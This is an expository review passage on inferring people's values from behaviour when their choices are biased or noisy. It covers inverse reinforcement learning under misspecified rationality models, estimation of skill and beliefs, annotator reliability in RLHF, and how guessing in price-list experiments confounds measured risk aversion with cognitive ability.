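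These gains disappear if the program has the wrong model. A simplified version of the frozen lake shows how bad this can be. Each of the two prizes is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the program starts by giving each of the 25 combinations a probability of 4 percent. The near prize is three steps away and the far one is six. A woman values the near prize at 1 and the far one at 4, but she looks only four steps ahead, so she doesn't see the far one and walks to the near one.

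A program with a correct model of how far she looks can rule out only the combinations in which the near prize is worth nothing, which raises the probability of the true combination from 4 to 5 percent. A program that models her as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 assumes that she saw both prizes and preferred the near one. Under the true values, 1 for the near prize and 4 for the far one, the odds of that choice would be exp(−30), so the program lowers the probability of the true combination from 4 percent to almost zero.

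Chan and colleagues found the same thing in their full simulations, where treating biased people as Boltzmann-rational could leave the program with a worse estimate than its initial guess. When the program was given the correct model of a person's bias, its results varied from one bias to another, but these differences were much smaller than the harm from using the wrong model.

A roughly correct model was often good enough. In many cases, a program that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. It even helped to mistake one form of short-sightedness for another, such as a low discount factor for a limit on how many steps someone looks ahead. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors, because in the random environments the program chose from a list of 64 reward functions that all gave rewards in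 the same three places. None of them was a shaped version of another that could turn a small error into a huge one.

### When the model fits one group better than another

Suppose two groups cross the frozen lake. Both value the near prize at 1 and the far one at 4, but people in the first group look ten steps ahead and people in the second look only four. An analyst who treats everyone as Boltzmann-rational will correctly conclude that the first group prefers the far prize, but wrongly conclude that the second prefers the near one. His model can fit both groups' behaviour equally well, so he can't detect the error by comparing how well it predicts each group.

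Theorem 3 suggests a better check when its conditions hold. Each group's inferred value has a typical error of at most the square root of 2/c times the divergence, so errors in the model could account for the whole gap between groups if the gap is smaller than the two errors combined. If the analyst's model is exactly right for one group and as wrong for the other as in the β = 1.2 example, the combined error could be about 0.26. An estimated gap of 0.2 would then be no evidence of a difference in values, but a gap of 1 would be.

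The analyst can't measure the divergence directly, because it compares the person's behaviour with what the model predicts at her true reward, which he doesn't know. He could instead give both groups a task in which he knows what they want, such as a game with cash prizes, and measure how far each group departs from the model's predictions. This works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in the game as in the behaviour he cares about.

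Some evidence suggests that models of planning fit some people better than others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The standard method, which assumes that people plan all the way to the end, predicted 55 percent of actions in the first task and 63 percent in the second. A method that assumes people look a limited distance ahead, and further in some situations than in others, predicted 65 and 72 percent.

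The two methods inferred similar rewards, so the cruder model may have done little harm here, although both methods could share an error. But how far ahead people looked, as measured, correlated with anxiety in the first task and with a form of impulsivity in the second. If an analyst compared anxious people with calm ones and assumed that everyone planned to the end, the model could be less accurate for one group than for the other.

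Improving the model of only one group can make a comparison worse. Suppose both groups on the lake look only four steps ahead. An analyst who treats them as Boltzmann-rational will wrongly conclude that both prefer the near prize, but he will correctly report that their values don't differ. If he then reads a study showing that the first group is short-sighted and corrects his model for that group alone, he will still believe that the second group prefers the near prize, and will wrongly report that the two groups have different values.

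## Methods that infer skill or beliefs together with values

An analyst who doesn't know how someone makes choices can try to infer it from the same behaviour used to infer that person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out if the person could be choosing in any possible way. Researchers have therefore built programs that allow for only certain ways of choosing, such as giving in to temptation or looking a limited number of moves ahead.

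### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that uses someone's walk to lunch to infer what she likes, what she believes and how she plans. It assumes she follows the Boltzmann formula but may be wrong about which places are open. She may also discount hyperbolically, so that a meal d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. The program has to infer β, k, her beliefs, how much she values each meal, and whether she foresees her own changes of mind. It starts by treating every combination of these within certain ranges as equally likely. Then it calculates how probable her walk would be under each combination, and uses Bayes' theorem to give more probability to the combinations that predict the walk best.

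In one example, a woman takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. The program infers that either her choices are very random or she planned to eat at the café and gave in to temptation.

A simplified calculation shows what the second explanation implies about her tastes. Suppose k is 1, the doughnut shop is four steps from where she starts, and the café is six. She sets out for the café, so at that point

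café / 7 > doughnut / 5

At the door of the doughnut shop, with two steps left to the café, she prefers the doughnut:

café / 3 < doughnut

The café must therefore be worth between 1.4 and 3 times as much to her as the doughnut. If k were 0.1, the range would be 1.14 to 1.2 times. Her walk is compatible with both values of k, but far fewer combinations of tastes fit the smaller value, so the program would assign a higher probability to the larger.

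A woman with the same tastes who knows her own weakness might take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. But if that route passes a noodle shop that is closed today, she may instead have been hoping for noodles. The program keeps both explanations. If she thought the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of how much she likes them.

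Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with those of people who saw the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people knew the walker had accurate information and had seen her favour the café before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program's three most likely explanations matched theirs.

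In the third experiment, people saw someone eat doughnuts twice and go to the café once, by the longer route. The program put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 percent. A version that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people, 54 percent said she preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to show that most people would say so.

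This comparison can't show whether the program was right, because the walkers were imaginary and the judges could make the same mistakes as the program. Evans and colleagues said that a priority for later work was to find a better standard than human judgement.

### Mistaken ideas about how things work

A person can also be wrong about what her actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate her beliefs about the effects of her actions from tasks whose goal is known, then use them to infer her goals in other tasks. They assume that her choices would be nearly optimal if her beliefs were true, and that her beliefs stay the same across tasks.

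Their method rests on an equation that connects the total value of an action to its immediate reward and its consequences:

Q(s,a) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the value of the situation that follows, and E averages over the outcomes she expects, which may differ from the real ones. Ordinary IRL solves for r on the assumption that she knows the real outcomes. In the training tasks, Reddy and colleagues know r, so they solve for the outcomes she expects. Their program searches for beliefs and Q values that make her observed actions as probable as possible, and penalises any that violate the equation.

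One training task isn't enough to infer what a person thinks each button does. If she is always heading for the same corner of a room, a belief that every button takes her straight there would explain everything she does. Training on tasks with different targets rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that she has only mixed up the buttons, so that the effect she expects from one button is really the effect of another.

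They tested this on a grid of 49 squares with a simulated person who was mistaken about which button did what. A standard IRL program assumed she knew what the buttons did and failed to learn her rewards. When the program used the beliefs estimated by the new method, it learned her rewards accurately. An older method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the new method, which estimates beliefs first.

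Then 12 people played Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game with nine possible landing sites. They often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity. The program inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. For each button press, a helper program worked out what the press would have done in the slower game, then took the action that came closest to producing that result in the real one. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

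Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence that the inferred beliefs were accurate. But a player who understood the physics perfectly and had slow reactions might press the same buttons. The help would suit her too, because it cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent. The method would then misclassify her lack of skill as a false belief. Reddy and colleagues note that people who know the real physics may plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to calculate. The difference hardly matters for the helper program, because either way it has correctly inferred where the player wants to go.

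The study also found no differences between the players. The program helped each person using beliefs it had estimated from earlier participants, and the researchers got the same result when they checked those beliefs against that person's own unassisted games.

### Animals that act rationally on false beliefs

Neuroscientists want to know what an animal believes while it makes a decision, so that they can look for the belief in its brain activity. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) try to infer the animal's beliefs and tastes together. They assume that, apart from a little Boltzmann noise, the animal does what is best given its own beliefs and tastes.

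A simulated animal forages at two boxes. Food appears in each box and disappears again, and a coloured light gives an unreliable clue about whether any is there. The animal can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest. The researchers see the lights and the animal's actions, but they don't know how often it thinks food appears and disappears, how much it trusts the lights, or how much it dislikes walking and pressing the button.

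Their program uses expectation–maximisation, which starts with a guess about all these quantities and alternates between two steps. In the first step, it estimates, for each moment, how likely the animal thought each box was to hold food. In the second, it adjusts its guess to make the animal's actions more probable.

After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the truth, but the program overestimated both how plentiful the animal thought the food was and how much it disliked pressing the button. The first error alone would predict too many presses, but the second offset it. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second animal with the estimated beliefs and tastes, it behaved almost exactly like the first. Wu and colleagues expect more data to shrink such errors. In a comparison of two real animals, though, errors like these could make one seem to dislike effort more than the other when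 they differ only in how much food they expect.

Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the method to smooth movement. In their task, an animal must steer to where a "firefly" briefly flashed. Neuroscientists had already given this task to animals in virtual reality. Kwon and colleagues trained neural networks to act well under every combination of beliefs and tastes within a range, then searched for the combination that best explained a simulated animal's path. With 500 fireflies, they closely recovered the simulated animal's beliefs and tastes.

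The simulated animals were rational, so these results show that the method works when its assumptions are true. The method allows for almost no lack of skill except random noise, so if a real animal plans badly in some consistent way, the method will attribute this to a false belief or an odd preference.

### Learning the biases from data

All these programs need someone to say in advance what kind of mistake a person might make. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing. They tested whether a program could instead learn how someone plans from data, with as few assumptions as possible. They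 considered three:

- The person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments.
- The person is close to optimal.
- For some tasks, the program knows what the person wants.

The first assumption alone isn't enough, since it still allows explanations with both signs reversed. Shah and colleagues therefore combined it with each of the others in turn, which gave them two algorithms.

Both use a *value iteration network*, a neural network built to plan. In ordinary value iteration, a program plans a route by repeatedly updating the value of each square on a map from the values of its neighbours, until the effect of a distant reward has spread across the map. The network does ten rounds of these updates, but with adjustable numbers in place of fixed rules, so training can make it a short-sighted or overconfident planner. A program can fit someone's behaviour better by changing these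 numbers, the rewards it attributes to that person, or both.

The *known-goals algorithm* first trains the network to predict what the person does in tasks whose rewards are known. It then keeps the network fixed and looks for the rewards that best explain her behaviour in the other tasks.

The *near-optimal algorithm* isn't given any of her rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner on simulated tasks, then finds the rewards that would best explain her behaviour if she planned that way. Starting from that network and those rewards, it adjusts both together.

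Shah and colleagues tried both on 12 simulated agents in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. One agent planned perfectly. Five had biases: two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each algorithm had 8,000 examples of behaviour, and the known-goals algorithm knew the rewards in 7,000 of them. The score is how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

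| Planner used to infer the rewards | Average over 12 agents | Perfect agent | Perfect agent with noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67 | 87 | 9 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 80 | 74 | 91 |
| Known-goals algorithm | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| Near-optimal algorithm | 86 | 89 | 91 |
| Exact calculation instead of a network | 72 | 98 | 9 |

On average, the two learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions. But when Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation, the score for the perfect agent rose to 98 percent. They concluded that the loss from using a network that plans only approximately "dwarfed" the advantage of learning biases.

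That conclusion is right for agents without noise. The exact planner did not account for biases, but it still scored 96 percent or more for four of the five biased agents and 87.5 percent for the short-sighted one. With noisy agents it often failed badly, and its average over all 12 agents was lower than that of either learning algorithm. People are noisy, but an exact planner that accounted for noise would probably have done better, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better for people.

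The near-optimal algorithm scored only 3 percent when it skipped its first stage and learned the planner and rewards together from scratch. Yet when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, this version predicted 72 percent of the perfect agent's moves, compared with 64 percent for the full version and 26 percent for the exact planner. Choosing the method that predicted behaviour best would therefore have meant choosing the one that learned nearly worthless rewards.

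Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between assuming particular biases and learning everything from data. They admit it is a very strong assumption that someone plans the same way across tasks, since people may use different shortcuts for different kinds of task. Learning a planner from one group of people and using it to infer another group's values would require an even stronger assumption.

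### Estimating each person's skill

If a program knows who did what, it can compare people with one another. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate how skilled each person is while learning from all of them how to do the task well. They assume that everyone is attempting the same ideal policy π* and falls short of it by acting at random some of the time. With n possible actions, a person with expertise ρ takes action a with probability

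P(a|s) = ρπ*(a|s) + (1 − ρ)/n

The program may let ρ depend on the situation, since someone can be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming. It picks the policy and the levels of expertise that make everyone's actions most probable.

Suppose there are four possible moves and the ideal policy always picks the best one. An expert with ρ = 0.9 plays the best move 92.5 percent of the time, and a novice with ρ = 0.2 plays it 40 percent of the time. The same probabilities would result if the ideal policy picked the best move only 92.5 percent of the time, the expert's ρ were 1 and the novice's were 0.22. In both cases the expert's ρ is 4.5 times the novice's, so the program can compare their skill even if it has inferred the wrong ideal policy. Beliaev and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, this ambiguity disappears if the program already knows which skills each situation requires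 and those skills overlap enough between situations.

In one simulated task, one of ten demonstrators was competent and the other nine acted almost at random. Ordinary imitation, which treats all demonstrators alike, produced a policy that scored 0.18 out of a possible 1, while the new method's scored 0.91. Using recordings of six people steering a robot arm to put a nut on a rod, the new method succeeded 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 62 percent for the best rival method.

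Beliaev and colleagues used chess to test whether the estimates reflect real skill. They took endgames with only kings and pawns from an online database and divided the players into five groups by rating. The program was told which group had played each game but not which group was strongest. Its estimates of expertise, from the weakest group to the strongest, were 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.9328 and 0.9329. This order is correct, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random, although the top two groups are almost tied.

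The method infers differences in skill by assuming that all players have the same values. If one group had been playing the variant in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins, the program would have rated that group as very bad at ordinary chess. An analyst who uses the method to compare people can therefore mistake differences in values for differences in skill, which is the opposite of assuming that anyone who loses a queen wanted to lose it.

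A later method, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024), infers a reward function as well as a policy. It gives each person i both a β and a bias ε, so that she acts as if her reward were

r(s,a) + ε_i(s,a)

It calls r the true reward and ε_i a driver's error in estimating r. But if a driver rates the coast road 2 units above r, ε_i is 2 whether she has misjudged the road or loves the sea. Calling ε_i an error is a normative assumption, and the formula fits her driving equally well without it.

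When people share the same values, differences in their skill can also help to identify those values. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* that watching worse experts alongside an optimal one can considerably shrink the set of rewards that fit the observed behavior.

### Estimating how much each person thinks

In the Boltzmann formula, the probability of a mistake depends only on how much worse the chosen option is, not on how hard the better option is to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone in a maze who walks to the orange star rather than the blue one when both are easy to reach. When the path to the orange star is just as long but harder to work out, she goes to the blue one, even though her preferences and the loss from choosing blue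 are unchanged.

They therefore replace β with a *budget* b, the number of steps of calculation that a person makes before she acts. The same person may think for longer on some occasions than on others, so the program estimates how often she uses each budget:

P(a|s) = Σ P(b | person) P(a | s, R, b)

P(a | s, R, b) is the probability that someone with reward function R takes action a in state s after b steps of search. The program needs a model of how people search for a good action, and in that model they must be able to stop at any time and still have an answer. Simulating 20 steps includes simulating the first 19, so the program can also test every smaller value of b with almost no extra computation.

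In the first test, simulated people looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. The program recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 percent of the simulated people's moves. A Boltzmann model predicted 20 percent and found no significant differences between the simulated people. Jacob and colleagues conclude that the program's remaining errors came entirely from mistakes in the rewards it had inferred. The program therefore learned how far people looked ahead much better than what they wanted, even though the data came from exactly the kind of planner it assumed.

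The second test used records of 948 games in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it. A thoughtful speaker will call a colour blue, even if most people would call it purple, when another of the three is more obviously purple. The budget is the number of times the speaker reasons about what the listener will understand. The program inferred that speakers in the least successful pairs always spoke literally, and that those in more successful pairs sometimes reasoned about the listener, but only in the hardest rounds. It predicted the intended colours about as accurately as a Boltzmann model, with 84.0 percent correct against 83.9 when the researchers grouped players by skill. The measure of skill came from the same games, so its match with the inferred budgets is weaker evidence than a match with an independent rating would be.

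Across about 75,000 moves from human chess games, the inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game.

The budget therefore tracks skill but isn't a pure measure of it. A strong player with ten seconds left may have the same budget as a weak one with an hour, though she is limited by time rather than skill. Including budgets also improved prediction only slightly. The model with budgets predicted 44.2 percent of moves, compared with 43.8 percent for the best rival model and 42.1 percent for a model that did no searching.

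In chess, Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wants to win, used a separate set of six million moves to learn how good each position is, and then estimated the budgets, so they didn't infer goals and budgets together. The result shows that behaviour can reveal differences in planning when the goal is known, but not that the method can tell whether two people differ in their goals or their budgets.

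### Separating careless judges from dissenting ones

Developers train language models partly on human annotators' judgements of which of two answers is better. Annotators often disagree. Some may be careless or lack the knowledge to judge, and others may want different things from an answer.

Beliaev and colleagues trace methods for rating annotators to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, who estimated observers' error rates. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. Its method estimates how reliable each annotator is and which answer is truly preferred, and uses each estimate to improve the other. The method assumes that every comparison has one true preference.

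Other methods use a separate β for each annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists four studies that do so. Some newer methods let β vary with the type of question or with the annotator's characteristics, including demographic ones. If groups of annotators want different things, these methods can make serious errors by treating that difference as a difference in skill.

Suppose 80 annotators prefer short answers and 20 prefer long ones, and everyone picks her favourite kind 88 percent of the time. A program fits one shared reward, with a β for each group. Because the majority dominates the data, the program decides that short answers are better by 1 unit and gives the majority a β of 2. The minority picks short answers only 12 percent of the time, and

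log(0.12 / 0.88) ≈ −2

so its β would have to be −2. If the program doesn't allow negative values, it will settle on 0, which means that the minority answers at random. In fact both groups are equally consistent.

*NUTMEG* (2025) tries to avoid this mistake by estimating a separate right answer for each group and judging each annotator's competence against her own group's answer instead of the overall consensus. In the example, it could estimate that short answers are right for one group and long answers for the other, and rate all 100 annotators equally competent. But it requires each annotator's group as an input, and someone with unusual tastes for her group will still look incompetent. It also can't identify why the groups differ. If the minority prefers long answers only because it wrongly believes they are more accurate, *NUTMEG* will still report a genuine disagreement.

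*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a theorem by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers can't identify types of annotator that aren't known in advance, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. For example, half the annotators may rank three answers A, B, C, while the other half rank them C, B, A. If each person compares only two answers, every comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone guessed. With full rankings, B always comes second, whereas people who guessed would put it second only a third of the time.

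*Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts often disagree about individual items in MultiPref, a dataset with judgements from both groups. An expert who rejects an answer that a crowdworker likes may have noticed an error in it, or may care more about precision and less about readability. Other annotators may not care either way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some judgements express no preference at all, and that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's preferences.

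An analyst can measure carefulness separately by mixing in questions whose answers are already known. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator's commitment either as the probability that she answers carefully instead of at random or as a number that works like β. If annotators who prefer long answers do as well on the known questions as everyone else, the analyst can give them the same β, and their other judgements then count as evidence of different values or beliefs. Reddy and colleagues used the same approach when they learned about players from tasks with known goals. Applying it to annotators assumes that they are as careful about matters of taste as about questions with a right answer.

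## Risk aversion and cognitive ability in the laboratory

In 2010, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues reported that in a representative sample of Germans, people who scored lower on tests of cognitive ability were more averse to risk. Other economists found the same among trainee truck drivers and Chilean school-leavers. Risk aversion normally counts as a value: someone who takes $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing gives up $10 on average because she likes certainty. But in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues argue that the people with lower scores may simply have made more mistakes.

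The two explanations call for different policies. People with low scores are less likely to own shares than others of similar wealth and education. If they dislike risk more, they may be right to stay out of the stock market, and a campaign to bring them in would work against their preferences. If they stay out by mistake, clearer financial products could help them.

### How guessing comes to look like caution

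Researchers often measure risk aversion with a *multiple price list*. Each row offers a choice between a safer and a riskier option, and one of the two gets steadily better from row to row. In a version that Dohmen and colleagues used, the risky option is always an even chance of $300 or nothing. The safe option is a sure payment that starts at $0 and rises by $10 a row to $190 in row 20. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payout, takes the gamble in the first 15 rows, is indifferent in row 16, where the sure payment is $150, and takes the sure payment in the last four. A risk-averse person switches to the sure payment earlier.

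Someone who ticks the boxes at random will take the sure payment in about ten rows, and the researcher will record her as risk-averse.

Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, give a simpler example with ten choices. In seven of them the risky option has the higher average payout, so a risk-neutral person takes the safe option three times. A person who guesses takes the safe option five times on average and looks risk-averse. If the safe option had the higher average payout in seven of the ten, guessing would make the same person look risk-seeking. Lists of choices of the first kind are more common because researchers expect most people to be risk-averse and want to measure how risk-averse they are.

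Some mistakes are visible in the answers. A person who takes the gamble, switches to the sure payment, then goes back to the gamble when the sure payment is even higher can't be following a steady preference. Among 672 students in Zurich, 5.7 percent switched more than once, and students who solved fewer puzzles on an intelligence test did so more often (a correlation of −0.21).

### The same people, two lists

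To test whether such mistakes could explain the link with ability, Andersson and colleagues gave people two lists with different biases. In 2008, Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of adults to an online experiment with real payments. About 11 percent took part, and 2,334 people finished. A year later, 1,396 of them returned for a second experiment. The researchers measured ability by how many of 20 visual puzzles a person solved in ten minutes.

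Both lists had ten rows, and every option was a coin toss. In the first list, the safer option paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns. The riskier one paid 5 crowns or a larger prize, which rose from 60 crowns in the first row to 220 in the last. A risk-neutral person would take the safer option in two rows. In the second list, the amounts were different, and she would take the safer option in five rows.

Suppose a person who never makes mistakes would take the safer option in s of the ten rows. Someone with the same tastes who picks at random with probability e will take it, on average, in

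s + e(5 − s)

rows. Mistakes therefore pull the count towards five, from whichever side it starts.

Ida and Karen, for instance, are both mildly risk-averse and prefer the safer option in three rows of the first list and seven of the second. Ida always chooses the option she prefers, but Karen guesses half the time, so she chooses the safer option in about four rows of the first list and six of the second. Karen therefore looks more risk-averse than Ida on the first list and less risk-averse on the second, though their preferences are the same.

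The Danish results followed this pattern. People who solved more puzzles made fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.073) and more on the second (0.114). Both correlations were statistically significant, and they also had opposite signs among the 905 people whom Andersson and colleagues could compare on both lists (−0.120 and 0.084). It is hard to think of a preference that would make the same able people bolder on one list and more cautious on the other. Some of the estimated effects of education changed sign in the same way.

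All these correlations are small. On the first list, differences in ability account for about half a percent of the variation in safe choices, so a modest amount of guessing can produce or reverse the association.

The change of sign shows that a single list can mislead, but it doesn't show that ability and risk aversion are unrelated. Dohmen and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that noise could also hide a real relationship.

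### Estimating noise and risk aversion together

To look for a hidden relationship, an analyst has to estimate how often each kind of person guesses, which is possible with two lists. Karen's counts of four and six are too close together to come from any steady attitude to risk, at least of the usual mathematical form. Guessing has narrowed the gap between her counts from four rows to two, so the analyst can use the size of the gap to estimate how often she guesses.

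Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, applied this idea to the 1,396 people who had completed both lists. In their model, the probability that a person takes the safer option is

P(safe) = (1 − 2ω)p + ω

Here p is the probability that she would take it if she considered the question. This probability depends on her risk aversion and on a second, milder kind of noise. With probability 2ω she doesn't consider the question and picks at random. If ω is assumed to be the same for everyone, its estimate is 0.26, so the model treats about half of all choices as guesses.

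They measured risk aversion by a coefficient that is 0 for a risk-neutral person and higher for people who dislike risk more. If x crowns are worth x^α to someone, her coefficient is 1 − α. The average was about 0.25. The table shows how much the coefficient changes with each characteristic, first in a model where noise is the same for everyone and then in one where noise can also vary with the characteristic. The figures are per puzzle solved, per point on a personality scale, per year of age, or for a long higher education compared with basic schooling. Asterisks mark estimates significant at the 5 percent level.

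| Characteristic | Same noise for everyone | Noise can vary | Link with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | −0.0088 | −0.0065 | Less* |
| Four or more years of higher education | −0.068 | −0.030 | Less* |
| Age | −0.0017 | −0.0019* | More* |
| Agreeableness | 0.0067* | 0.0069* | No clear link |
| Openness to experience | 0.0056* | 0.0053* | No clear link |
| Extraversion | −0.0048* | −0.0045* | No clear link |
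| Conscientiousness | 0.0046 | 0.0043 | No clear link |

Andersson and colleagues conclude that ability is related to noise and not to risk preference. The link to noise is well supported, since each extra puzzle solved lowered the estimated share of guesses by almost two percentage points. The lack of a link to risk preference is less certain. Correcting for noise shrank the coefficient for ability by only about a quarter, and the margin of error of the corrected estimate includes both zero and the uncorrected estimate. When they used only the first list, ability stayed significantly related to risk aversion even after they let noise vary. The reversal between the lists is therefore better evidence than the corrected estimate that ability is unrelated to risk preference.

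Two studies that corrected for noise in other ways still found a correlation between ability and risk preference. Chapman and colleagues (2018) chose each person's questions to reduce the effect of noise. Jagelka (2020) estimated the noise but didn't use lists with opposite biases.

The correction changed the results for personality much less. Agreeable and open people were still more risk-averse, and extraverts less so, by almost the same amounts as before. The method can therefore find differences in risk preference that noise doesn't explain. Older people were slightly less risk-averse, which their more frequent guessing had partly hidden before the correction. Women guessed more often than men, but they were significantly more risk-averse only when the model left out personality.

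### What the published studies add up to

If guessing causes the link with ability, the results of published studies should depend on the lists they used. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues collected 62 correlations between ability and risk aversion from 30 studies with 18,422 participants. The average was −0.03, with a 95 percent interval from −0.08 to 0.02, so they found no credible association. But the results varied much more across studies than chance would explain. The correlation was credibly negative in eleven studies and credibly positive in six.

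Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues sorted the correlations by how a person who guessed would look on each list:

| A person who guesses looks | Number of correlations | Average correlation between ability and risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 36 | −0.10 |
| Risk-neutral | 10 | 0.02 |
| Risk-seeking | 14 | 0.01 |

They could not classify the other two. The first row fits the theory that guessing explains the link, because people with low scores looked more risk-averse where guessing would make them look that way. The last row fits less well. On those lists, guessing should make people with low scores look less risk-averse, which would produce a clearly positive correlation, but the average correlation was almost zero.

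Misclassified lists might be part of the reason. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues use the list from Dohmen and colleagues to explain how guessing can look like risk aversion, but in their data they classify it as a list where guessing looks like a taste for risk. In their regression, the bias of a list strongly predicted the correlation, but they define the measure of bias in two opposite ways, so the simple averages are more reliable. It made no difference whether a study used an intelligence test or a short test of the ability to resist tempting wrong answers.

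People with low scores might also use simple rules instead of guessing. Someone who looks only at the worst possible result will take every sure payment and seem extremely risk-averse, while someone who looks only at the best will take every gamble. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues accept that people may use such rules, but argue that this wouldn't explain why the correlations vary with the bias of the list.

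Lilleholt reached a slightly different conclusion in a larger 2019 meta-analysis, which included experiments where people learn the odds from experience. It found a small negative correlation between ability and risk aversion when people could only gain money, and none when they could lose some. When Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues pooled Lilleholt's data, the average correlation was −0.05, with an interval from −0.07 to −0.03. This association is credible and well within the range that their own data allow. Any relationship is therefore tiny in both meta-analyses, since a correlation of −0.05 would account for a quarter of one percent of the variation in measured risk aversion. The bias of the lists also helped to predict the correlations in Lilleholt's data.

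### Guessing because the question isn't worth the effort

Belzil and Jagelka (2024), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, treat guessing as a choice. In their model, a person first judges whether a question is worth thinking about. If so, she picks the option she prefers, with some remaining noise; otherwise, she answers at random.

Belzil and Jagelka applied the model to 1,224 Canadian high-school seniors. Each student made 55 choices between lotteries, and one of those choices counted for real money. Thirty of the choices came in simple lists, where the chance of the higher payment rose by ten percentage points from row to row until the last row made it certain and everyone should have taken the riskier option. The other 25 came in more complex lists with no such easy pattern. Slightly more than 10 percent of students switched back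 and forth on the simple lists, compared with two-thirds on the complex ones. Belzil and Jagelka estimate that the median student made enough effort on all the simple choices but on only about 60 percent of the complex ones.

On the complex lists, the median coefficient of risk aversion was 0.91 if they ignored lack of effort and 0.60 if they allowed for it, so ignoring it inflated the median by about 50 percent. Someone with a coefficient of 0.60 would value an even chance of $10 or $100 at about $41, while someone with a coefficient of 0.91 would value it at about $34. On the simple lists, the median was 0.68 either way. Allowing for lack of effort therefore brought the results from the two kinds of list much closer together, which is some evidence that the correction works.

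The size and direction of the error also depended on the person. Guessing would make a student look more cautious if she would take the riskier lottery in nine rows out of ten when paying attention, and bolder if she would take it in only one. A researcher can't design a list that is balanced for both kinds of student, and subtracting the same amount from everyone's score wouldn't help either.

Belzil and Jagelka also found that students' tendency to make an effort on the lotteries predicted their scores on an international numeracy test, where little depended on the result. Some of what researchers record as ability may therefore be willingness to try, which would affect both the puzzles and the price lists. A student who guesses because the prize isn't worth the effort may be revealing a value, but that value isn't her attitude to risk.

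### Children, and a sex difference that changed direction

Similar work on children supports the result for ability but not the one for personality. Chavez, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences*, studied 2,204 fifth-graders in Mianzhu, China, who completed six price lists and an intelligence test. Teachers rated the children's personalities. Intelligence and personality had only weak direct effects on risk preference, but strong effects on how precisely the children chose and how often they guessed. In Denmark, personality had stayed related to risk preference after the correction. The results might differ because the Danish participants were adults, or because they rated their own personalities.

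The same data show that a comparison of groups can depend heavily on the model. In a standard model, girls were 12 percent more risk-averse than boys, in line with decades of research. When Chavez and colleagues allowed a child's errors to persist from one choice to the next, the difference disappeared. When they also allowed risk aversion to change with the size of the prize, boys were 29 percent more risk-averse than girls.

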